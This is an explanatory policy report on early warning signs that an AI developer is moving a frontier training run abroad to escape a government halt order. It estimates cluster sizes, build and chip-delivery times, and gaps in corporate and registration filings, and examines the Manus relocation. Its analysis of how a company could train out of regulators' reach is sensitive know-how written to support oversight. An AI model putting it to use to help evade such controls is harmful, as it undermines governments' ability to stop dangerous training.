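# Early warning signs that an AI developer is preparing to move training offshore

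## What does moving AI training offshore involve?

Moving AI training offshore means carrying out a training run abroad that would otherwise have taken place in the developer's home country (a *relocated run*). This matters to governments because several 2026 proposals would let the state restrain frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. A developer determined to train despite a *halt order*, a binding government instruction to stop training or not to start, could look for a country where the order has no force.

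The preparations would leave traces, such as a lease, a new subsidiary or a shipment of chips. It is hard to tell whether these would appear early enough for a regulator to use, because there is little direct evidence. Most documented cases of training abroad involve Chinese developers who lawfully used machines in third countries to gain access to American chips. They were seeking hardware rather than avoiding a halt to training, so their timetables are only partly applicable. A lead time counts as observed if it comes from a real case. Many others are calculated from what the work requires, or simply assumed, and are less reliable.

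### What a training run needs

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*, which a training run sets. The software feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the model's predictions are from the real data, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A frontier run repeats this step for weeks or months. The software periodically saves a *checkpoint*, which holds the weights and the optimizer state (the running record the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustments). A run that stops can resume from its last checkpoint, and nothing in the file ties it to a particular building or country.

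No single chip can do this much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers train on a *cluster*, a large group of AI chips networked to train one model together. Because the chips constantly exchange results, the same number of chips spread across many small sites is much less useful.

A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, gives a sense of how much computing is involved. It would apply to systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At an assumed $2 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a chip often used as a unit of computing power, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would take about ten weeks to provide them. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs about 42 megawatts throughout.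 A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them for the same work.

The developer also needs the training data, the code that runs the process, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together when some of them fail. It needs money and a legal entity, because landlords, power companies and customs offices deal with registered companies. Data, code and weights can be sent abroad over a network, and many of the engineers can work remotely, but a training run has to take place where the chips and electricity are. The time a developer needs to arrange all this depends heavily on how much of it already exists.

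### Renting, building and leaving

People use "moving offshore" for three undertakings that have little in common beyond the border.

In a *rented run*, the developer leases an existing cluster in another country, copies its data and code there, and trains one model. Its headquarters, staff and most assets stay in the home country, and the developer moves no hardware across a border.

In a *foreign build-out*, the developer builds or commissions enough computing capacity abroad for all its future training runs. It legally remains a company of its home country but no longer needs machines there to train its models. The build-out requires land, a grid connection and a large number of imported chips.

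In a *full exit*, the whole company moves abroad, including its headquarters. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this case. It argues that a company seeking to be free of American leverage would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and that the US government could and probably would prevent this. That conclusion depends heavily on the difficulty of getting millions of chips out of the country. A rented run does not involve shipping chips out, so that part of the argument does not apply to it.

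The table sets out what the home government keeps in each case, taking the United States as the home country.

| Home-country lever | Rented run | Foreign build-out | Full exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting or switching off the machines | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Fines and prosecutions against the company and its executives | Kept | Kept | Mostly lost once people and assets have left |
| Orders to the cloud provider | Kept if the provider is American | Lost if the developer owns the site | Lost if the developer owns the site |
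| Export controls on chips | Little use, since the chips are already abroad | Kept while the site still needs chips | Kept while the company still needs chips |
| Controls on the transfer of weights | Kept until the files have left | Kept until the files have left | Kept until the files have left |
| Blocking payments and freezing assets | Kept | Kept | Kept for whatever passes through American banks |

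A rented run is the quickest of the three options to arrange and the hardest to stop by controlling hardware, but it leaves the developer almost entirely exposed to penalties at home. The AI Kill Switch Act would set a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a statute applied that figure to training, a ten-week run would incur $1.4 billion in fines, fourteen times the computing cost of a run at the act's threshold. A company with its customers and bank accounts in the United States could not ignore fines of that size.

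The president could also block a developer's lease payments to a foreign landlord. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. This doesn't require a vote in Congress, but it does require an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks frontier AI slipping out of American control would probably qualify. An American developer would presumably contest that, on the grounds that the threat would be the developer itself and not something foreign.

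Some export controls, by contrast, depend on where a company has its headquarters. The newest example is the Remote access rule, an interim final rule on advanced chips and overseas data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put it into effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two license requirements relevant to offshore training. The first covers advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The second covers shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying buyers and users headquartered, or with an ultimate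 parent headquartered, in the United States.

An American developer can therefore use that exclusion to equip a site in Malaysia, but only if the exporter reports the transaction. If the developer moves its headquarters out of the United States, it loses the exclusion, and every later shipment to Malaysia needs a license. A full exit would thus make it harder to equip the foreign sites the developer would then depend on. The rule places no comparable restriction on an American company that rents an existing cluster in, say, Japan. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to keep existing restrictions, which concern foreign users of American chips, from being "circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

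The US government has also applied export controls to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode concerned the use of finished models, not training, but it suggests that a developer planning to send weights to a foreign site cannot count on the government continuing to allow such transfers.

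### Why warning matters

A halt order can cover a company's conduct abroad if the law behind it goes that far, but the home state has no inspectors in the foreign data center, and the host government may see no reason to help. The home state can still put pressure on the people, money and suppliers within its reach. That pressure is most effective before training begins, while the developer still depends on others for a signed lease, a bank transfer, a shipment, or perhaps an American cloud company's cooperation. Once training has finished, the model is a file that anyone holding it can copy, so a fine would punish the developer without removing the model.

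AI companies are not the only ones with an incentive to go abroad. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments competing over AI must balance the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies shop for the laxest rules, against the risk of fragmentation, in which every country's rules differ. Lancieri adds that clubs of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules, though divergent interests make this harder. Developers would still have many places to rent a cluster if one country imposed a halt alone, but fewer if several countries did so together.

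### The proposals of late 2026

As of late November 2026, the US federal government had no express power to halt AI training, only a proposal for one. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, was in committee. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system. However, Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. A model still in training is not yet offered to anyone, so the bill as introduced seems not to cover the case in which moving offshore would matter.

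Other proposals would go further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and set up a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

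The heads of the laboratories have also changed their positions, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has shifted the most on this point. In June he wanted government to be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By 30 November he had extended the proposed power to training, writing that government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

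This power would stop particular training runs, not AI development in general. The November essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Relocation becomes a concern when a company disagrees with an order to stop, since a company that delays voluntarily has no reason to move.

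*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement is not a halt order, though a government could make it law.

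Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think all of this is too mild. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. They support giving the government power to block training, though they expect this to involve contested judgement calls. They have more confidence in capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Such a cap would have to include clusters abroad, or a developer could stay under it at home and rent more computing power elsewhere.

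### Lead time, and how much of it a regulator can use

A *warning sign* is an observable event that is more likely if a developer is preparing to move a training run offshore than if it is not. Even weak evidence can meet this definition. A foreign lease can count even if nearly all foreign leases are due to ordinary expansion. Public talk of leaving may barely count, since Redwood Research observes that AI companies have already tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation.

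The *lead time* of a sign runs from its first occurrence to the first step of the relocated run. If the developer began the run at home and carries on from a checkpoint, the first step abroad is the one that counts. The clock starts when the event happens and not when somebody notices it, so a long lead time can be useless in practice. What a regulator can work with is the *usable lead time*:

usable lead time = lead time − reporting delay − response time

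The reporting delay is the time before the regulator learns of the sign. The response time is what it then needs to act.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer signs a lease on a foreign cluster 120 days before training starts. The regulator learns of the lease after 45 days and needs another 30 to issue an order. The usable lead time, between the order and the start of training, is 120 − 45 − 30 = 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. If a similar duty covered foreign leases, which the bill does not propose, the usable lead time would rise to 75 days.

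The result can also be negative. If the regulator learns of the lease from a newspaper on day 100, its order comes ten days after training has begun. In a ten-week run, six-sevenths of the training would remain, so the order would still have some value. But the developer would already have a checkpoint and could try to resume training elsewhere.

The 30-day response depends on the regulator already having the power to act. Amodei wrote in his June essay, "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department's rules would be due 90 days after enactment. Even if Congress extended the act to training and passed it on the day the lease came to light, the rules would come 15 days too late (120 − 45 − 90 = −15). By contrast, the Commerce Department used existing powers to impose and then lift controls on Anthropic's models within June.

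## What must be in place before a relocated run can start, and how long does it take?

Before a relocated run can start, the developer needs a powered building, AI chips, a working cluster, its training data and code, and staff who can operate the machines. The lead time of a warning sign depends on how much of this work remains when the sign appears.

Some of this work can overlap. The developer can order chips while contractors are still putting up the building, and its engineers can prepare the data at home at any point. The exception is *bring-up*, the job of installing, connecting and testing a cluster until it can train reliably. Bring-up needs both the chips and a hall with power, so it has to wait for whichever comes later:

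cluster ready = later of (powered site, delivered chips) + bring-up

earliest start = latest of (cluster ready, data and code ready, staff access ready)

In a hypothetical case, the site takes 12 months to prepare, chip delivery takes six, bring-up takes two, work on the data and code takes two, and setting up remote access for staff takes a week. Training could start after 14 months, which is the time needed for the site and then bring-up. Faster chip delivery wouldn't help, because the chips would have to wait for the site. If the developer found an empty hall that already had power, chip delivery would become the slowest step and training could start after eight months. If it found a working cluster, the longest remaining step would be the two months of work on the data and code, which it could do at home before approaching a landlord.

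Frontier developers have moved from the quick end of this range to the slow end. They once rented small amounts of computing power, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A developer that wants to do only one training run abroad could rent again, but only if a large enough cluster already exists there.

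### How large must the foreign cluster be?

AI companies usually don't disclose how much computing they use to train their models, but Anthropic gave a figure on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main stage, according to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

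An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, one of the number formats that developers use for training. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that 40% of this is useful, or 4×10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

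At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, above the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. If only 30% of the chips' capacity were useful, the same cluster would need 129 days. The calculation covers one successful run and leaves out experiments, false starts and time lost to broken chips. A developer that had already done its experiments at home could skip most of that extra work abroad.

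A run needs considerably fewer chips if they are newer. The usual unit for comparing chips is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing power of one H100. According to the copy of Epoch AI's data center database that Globaia (2026) hosts, the cloud company CoreWeave has a building in Dalton, Georgia, with 12,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Together they are equivalent to 32,239 H100s, or about 2.5 per chip.

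The next generation of chips, Rubin, is harder to convert into H100-equivalents. The data center company Nscale plans to install more than 30,000 Rubin chips at Narvik in northern Norway, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100-equivalents there, or about nine per chip. However, Epoch AI bases its equivalents on 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, puts Rubin's speedup from switching to 8-bit at 4.4 times, compared with two times for older chips. By those figures, a Rubin chip would equal only about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

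These are the calculated numbers of chips for a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days, with 40% useful capacity throughout:

| Chip | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| B300 | 11,900 | 5,900 |
| Rubin | about 7,500 | about 1,700 |

Which column applies is uncertain. Nesov used to think that Anthropic trained its Opus models in 8-bit and now, after the disclosure, guesses 16-bit.

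The site also needs less power. In the same database, a Microsoft building in San Antonio holds about 32,400 H100s and uses 47 megawatts for its computing equipment. The Dalton building provides the same computing power on 28 megawatts. Finished clusters of this size exist outside the United States. CoreWeave has one in Norway with about 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*. A developer using the whole cluster would need 57 days to perform 10^26 operations.

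Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models, but probably not the largest. Nesov thinks its Mythos and Fable models may have used more, and guesses 1.5×10^27 operations for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. A developer would need about 450,000 H100-equivalents to finish that run in 96 days, and few foreign sites are that large. One is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents on 473 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, but that total covers ten buildings, which may not work as a single cluster.

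A halt order might target a run smaller than the very largest, though. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations, training methods developed since would produce an equally capable model with 10^26. The Norwegian cluster could then train a model near the 2026 frontier. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established. IT之家 reports that Anthropic now wants rules for large developers to apply from 10^25 operations. A run of that size needs only 3,000 H100s for 96 days.

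### Building the site

xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known fast build. xAI and Nvidia built the facility and its 100,000-chip computer in 122 days in 2024, according to NVIDIA (2024). Early advice to xAI had been that it would take 24 months, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The company later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

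xAI's Memphis data center had two advantages that a developer rushing to build abroad might lack. xAI converted a disused Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, so the 122 days do not include constructing a new building. It also took chips meant for Tesla, according to Fortune (2024), which shortened the wait for hardware. The start date is uncertain, since Fortune reports that xAI chose the site in June 2024, while xAI's own timeline puts the ground-breaking in May.

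The fastest large build since then seems to be xAI's second Memphis site. About 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running there by 19 October 2025, just under eight months after contractors began clearing land on 28 February, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Bisnow, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The two estimates for the Memphis site may differ because they count different stages as finished. By early September the site had enough cooling for about 200 megawatts, but contractors had not fully connected the gas turbines that would power it.

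Meta has tried to build faster by housing chips in climate-controlled tents. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite review of 138 American projects scheduled for 2025, found that these tents were the quickest to come online. At one site, the first tents were standing eight weeks after land clearing began. But Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average. Across the whole sample, the median build was five months shorter than in earlier years.

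Builders in Johor are also quick. 虎嗅's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that operators with Chinese backing take nine to twelve months to acquire and level the land, connect power, install cooling and hand over the halls, but it does not break this down by project. Epoch AI's dates for DayOne's Nusajaya campus suggest a slower build, with land clearing in June 2023 and the first 50 megawatts in operation by December 2024, 19 months later. But the December date comes from the earliest archived copy of a company web page, so the buildings may have opened well before then, and both accounts could be right.

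Elsewhere, construction commonly takes about 18 months. CoreWeave's Norwegian building was under construction by January 2024 and apparently operating in July 2025, according to Globaia. In Abu Dhabi, contractors began clearing land for OpenAI's Stargate campus in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects the first 200 megawatts for December 2026. That estimate relies on a satellite image from November 2025, and a similar data center in nearby Ajman has been delayed by more than a year. Progress has been slower in Narvik, where site preparation began in July 2023 and Epoch AI had still found no chips in operation three years later.

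Adding a building to an existing campus can save time. At Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, the first two buildings opened almost three years after land clearing. The third was a partly built shell in June 2025 and was running by April 2026, according to Globaia. Conversions can still run late. Core Scientific, which owned the Dalton site, agreed in June 2024 to rebuild it for CoreWeave and expected to open it in the first half of 2025. In May 2025 the site had only a cleared pad. Core Scientific finished the work around October, 16 months after the contract.

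Sites planned to reach a gigawatt take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to do so, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). These timelines are a poor guide for a run of 10^26 operations because it needs only around 3% of that power.

All these durations come from projects that actually started. Companies had announced nearly 600 American data center projects for 2026, totaling over 30 gigawatts. SynMax now expects about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts.

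### Getting power

Getting a grid connection can take longer than constructing the building, and part of the wait may come before any work is visible. Epoch AI's database generally measures time from land clearing, so it leaves out any time the operator spent negotiating with a power company before that.

The grid now limits growth in Johor more than generating capacity does, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie concluded in June 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). At the end of 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had supply agreements for 5.9 gigawatts in total but were drawing only 405 megawatts. A developer might get electricity sooner by taking over one of these agreements than by applying for a new one, if the wires to the site exist.

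xAI avoided the wait at Colossus 2 by generating its own electricity. It put natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI. Old factories offer another shortcut. The Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a planned site, already has a substation, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* points out. Both methods depend on local conditions, so a developer could not count on repeating them in a country it had just chosen.

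The developer could instead lease an empty hall that already has power. Data center vacancy rates are 23.3% in Bangkok and 20.5% in Jakarta, but only 4.9% in Singapore and 0.7% in Johor, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank reported by TechRepublic. These rates cover data center space in general, and a hall designed for ordinary servers may need new cooling and wiring before it can hold a dense AI cluster. That work would add back some of the construction time.

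### Getting the chips

Chip delivery is the hardest step to put a date on because buyers and suppliers rarely publish when an order was placed or filled. Delivery times from before the 2026 memory shortage may also be a poor guide, since an AI chip cannot ship without its memory.

According to 虎嗅, news came out in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had leased a B300 cluster in Indonesia for use from 2027 at the earliest. This is indirect evidence of a wait of at least five months, though the wait could have been for the building rather than the chips.

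Large customers can add chips faster. At Colossus 2, xAI added a second cluster of about 110,000 chips by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by mid-June, according to Epoch AI. A company buying on that scale presumably ordered long in advance, so the pace of installation is weak evidence of how long a new order would take.

The range of three to nine months for a new order is therefore an assumption. The wait could be much shorter for a developer that already has chips on order for a domestic site, because it could try to redirect the shipment. xAI's use of Tesla's supply shows that redirecting chips can save considerable time, although that transfer crossed no border and needed no export license.

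Export limits can slow delivery even when chips are available. Reported agreements would let the operators of the Abu Dhabi campus buy about 100,000 advanced chips a year, according to Epoch AI. The 11,900 B300s in the table would use around six weeks of that allowance. The limit would do little to hold up one run of 10^26 operations, but a run 15 times larger would need more than a year's allowance.

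### Bringing up the cluster

The fastest bring-up on record took 19 days, from the arrival of the first rack at xAI's Colossus cluster to the start of training. The figure comes from NVIDIA, which had an interest in advertising the speed because it sold xAI the chips and network equipment. Its announcement doesn't specify how many of the 100,000 chips were working on day 19. A developer can start training on part of a cluster and add the rest later, so 19 days may be the time it took to get only part of Colossus working.

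Ordinary projects take longer. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and networking, and it postpones the date if cooling or power is still missing. For the last four buildings at Nusajaya, which were nearly complete in April 2026, Epoch AI allowed three months to finish construction and another three to reach full capacity. The second period is closer to bring-up, so three months is a reasonable slow estimate, but it is a forecaster's assumption rather than a direct observation.

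A developer that rents a cluster already used to train models avoids most of this work. It would still want to test the chips and network with its own software before starting a run that costs more than $100 million. This testing might take one to two weeks, though that figure is an assumption.

### Data, code and staff

The best-documented case of preparing data and code comes from a Chinese company that trained in Malaysia. In March 2025 it sent four engineers from Beijing with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives, because it expected a network transfer to take months. Colleagues at home had spent more than eight weeks refining the datasets and debugging the training program, 虎嗅 reports, because changes would be harder to make abroad. A developer could do all of this while searching for a cluster, so it would delay the start only if left until last.

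Code written for one kind of chip may take longer to move. Some American developers train on chips designed by Google or Amazon, and the cluster they find abroad may have only Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried a similar switch within China in 2025, when Huawei sent engineers to help it train a model on Huawei's chips. They ran into instability, software problems and slow communication between chips, and DeepSeek repeatedly postponed the model, according to 虎嗅. Nvidia's software is more mature, so moving code to its chips should be easier, but a developer that has never trained on the type of chip it rents could still need months beyond the eight weeks.

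Staffing is unlikely to delay the start. After the first trips with suitcases, Chinese companies switched to remote work, with engineers in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai logging in to clusters in Southeast Asia and northern Europe. The data center's own technicians can replace failed parts. Setting up accounts and secure connections might take a few days to two weeks, though this is also an assumption.

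### From bare land or from a finished cluster

Some of these steps have a record behind them and others do not:

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site on bare land, with power | 8 months | 19 months, in some places over 3 years | Observed |
| Site converted from an existing one | 4 months | 16 months | Observed, one case each |
| Chip delivery, new order | 3 months | 9 months | Assumed |
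| Bring-up of a new cluster | 19 days | 3 months | Fast figure observed, slow figure assumed |
| Data and code | No delay if ready in advance | 2 months, more for an unfamiliar type of chip | One observed case |
| Staff access | A few days | 2 weeks | Assumed |

These durations overlap, so they can't simply be added up. The eight months for Colossus 2 and the 18 months for CoreWeave in Norway cover the time until each site was operating, so they already include the chips. The four months for the first Colossus also include bring-up. The nine to twelve months for Johor end when the operator hands over the halls. If the chips arrive before the halls are ready and bring-up takes 19 days to three months, a developer starting from bare land in Johor could begin training after about 10 to 15 months. If it leased an empty hall with power and suitable cooling, the start date would depend mainly on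 chip delivery, and it could begin in about four to 12 months.

If the cluster is already built, the wait falls to between one week and about two months from the day the developer gets access. Starting in one week requires that the data and code are ready and that the developer already knows the type of chip.

Renting is also far cheaper for a single run. A typical data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At that rate, a 28-megawatt site would cost $1.2 billion, almost nine times the $139 million in rent. A developer trying to finish one model before a government could stop it would have little reason to build its own site.

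The developer would still need to find a free cluster. Large clusters usually have tenants, and OpenAI may already be using the one in Norway. Waiting for another customer's lease to end could take longer than all the technical work, unless the developer had reserved the capacity or was already the tenant.

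## What do new foreign companies and staff transfers reveal?

A developer that rents a foreign cluster for one run may not need a foreign company. The American company can sign the contract, pay from its existing bank account and give its engineers remote access. The absence of a new subsidiary is therefore weak evidence that training is staying onshore. A developer has more reason to create a subsidiary if the cluster's provider or the host government wants a local customer, if it plans to employ people there, or if it hopes that a separate legal entity will be harder for its home government to reach.

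### What each legal step leaves on record

Registering a company takes hours or days in business hubs such as Singapore and London. The public register then shows the company's name, address, directors and shareholders. A regulator that checked these registers daily could find a new subsidiary within a week, if it knew what to look for. But the subsidiary can have an unfamiliar name, and its only shareholder can be a holding company in the Cayman Islands, where shareholder lists are private.

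The new company needs a bank account, which may take weeks to open because banks check who owns their corporate customers. No public register lists these accounts. An American company with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them to the Treasury, but the report isn't due until 15 April of the following year, with an automatic extension to 15 October.

Moving intellectual property into the subsidiary takes a contract, which the two companies can sign in a day and keep private because they have the same owner. The US patent office publishes patent transfers that owners choose to record, but a frontier developer's most valuable assets are its code, training methods and weights, which nobody has to register. The parent must report foreign subsidiaries, and many transfers of property to them, in its tax return. If it created a subsidiary in January 2027, the return would be due in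 April 2028, or in October 2028 with an extension. Tax returns are confidential, so the regulator might not see the entry even then.

Moving the ultimate parent company to another country is a much larger undertaking. Usually a new foreign company takes over the old parent's shares. If the parent is listed, its shareholders vote on the move, and the company files public documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) beforehand. Burger King announced in August 2014 that its parent would move to Canada through a merger, and completed the deal that December. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, took from June 2014 to January 2015 to move its parent to Ireland. A private developer needs only the consent of its board and investors, and they might not tell anyone.

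| Legal step | Where it shows | When |
|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary | Host country's company register | Within days |
| New subsidiary | Parent's US tax return (confidential) | 4 to 21 months later |
| New subsidiary of a listed company | Annual report, which can omit small subsidiaries | Up to 14 months later |
| Foreign bank account | Report to the US Treasury (confidential) | 4 to 21 months later |
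| Transfer of patents | US patent office records | Whenever the owner records it, if ever |
| Transfer of code, methods or weights | No public register | Possibly never |
| New foreign parent, listed company | SEC filings | Months before completion |
| New foreign parent, private company | Foreign company register, and a New York filing from 2027 | After the change |

A new foreign subsidiary is weak evidence by itself because it costs little to set up and developers often open foreign offices to sell their products. Moving the headquarters is much stronger evidence because it has few ordinary benefits for an American developer. The company would lose the headquarters-based exclusion in the Remote access rule, and US tax law would generally still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned at least 80% of the new parent. A transfer of core intellectual property is in between, because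 multinational companies also do this to save tax. But a developer can carry out a rented run without moving its headquarters or its intellectual property, so a regulator who waits for either move might miss the run.

### Does New York's registration system capture a move?

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a private developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more. Developers must also give their principal place of business and the address of each office in New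 York.

A developer has to renew this filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or the information changes materially. The filing would show a new foreign parent or a change of headquarters, but only after the event, and the rule doesn't specify how many days the developer has to update it. It would probably miss a new foreign subsidiary, because developers don't have to list subsidiaries or foreign offices.

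The rule on model ownership also has a gap. If a foreign subsidiary trains a new model, it can own the model from the start, so no transfer takes place. The act counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Over a 96-day run, that is $96,000, less than a thousandth of the $139 million the computing might cost. The attorney general can also sue over some violations of the act, but the maximum penalty, according to EconoTimes, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties would hardly deter a developer willing to defy a halt order.

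### Manus

The best-documented change of headquarters by an AI company is the move by Manus, a Chinese start-up whose software carries out multi-step tasks such as screening job applicants. Manus was not a frontier developer. Companies of this kind depend on models that others have trained, as an analyst explained in TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*. The case shows how a corporate move looks from outside, but it did not lead to the relocation of a training run.

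Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in Beijing in April 2022. A Singapore company of the same name, wholly owned by a Cayman Islands parent, followed in August 2023. Anyone could have found it in Singapore's register about 22 months before the headquarters moved. But Manus did not launch its product until March 2025, so in 2023 the entry would have looked like any other start-up's foreign subsidiary.

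By mid-2025 Manus's founders had shifted operational control from the Beijing company to the Singapore one, according to UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney analysis that dates the headquarters move to June. The news came out in July. TMTPost learned of layoffs in Beijing on 8 July, and that night the company told a Chinese news site that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently, as TechNode (2025) reported. By 11 July someone had apparently cleared Manus's accounts on two Chinese social networks and deleted a post about a partnership with Alibaba, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). Such cuts at home are a stronger sign than a new foreign office, but here they came after the move.

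Even after the move, an outsider would have struggled to tell how much of the company had gone. The accounts agree that about 40 core technical staff went to Singapore, but differ on the company's total headcount. UTS counts 40 out of 120, or a third. TMTPost and TechNode give 120 as the headcount in China around the time of the layoffs. If that figure excludes those who had already left, the share was nearer a quarter. KrASIA reported that Manus was also hiring in California and Tokyo, and cited a Singapore newspaper's statement that Butterfly Effect was still based in China.

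Manus had several motives for moving abroad. KrASIA and TMTPost point to its difficulty in getting Nvidia chips and the expectations of its American investors, and UTS adds that the founders wanted to sell the company for billions of dollars. Escaping an order to stop training was not among the motives.

In December 2025 Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, according to 南风窗's *跑不了了* (2026), a Chinese magazine article. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Xiao and a co-founder, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report described in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information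 on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry said the next day it had no information about this.

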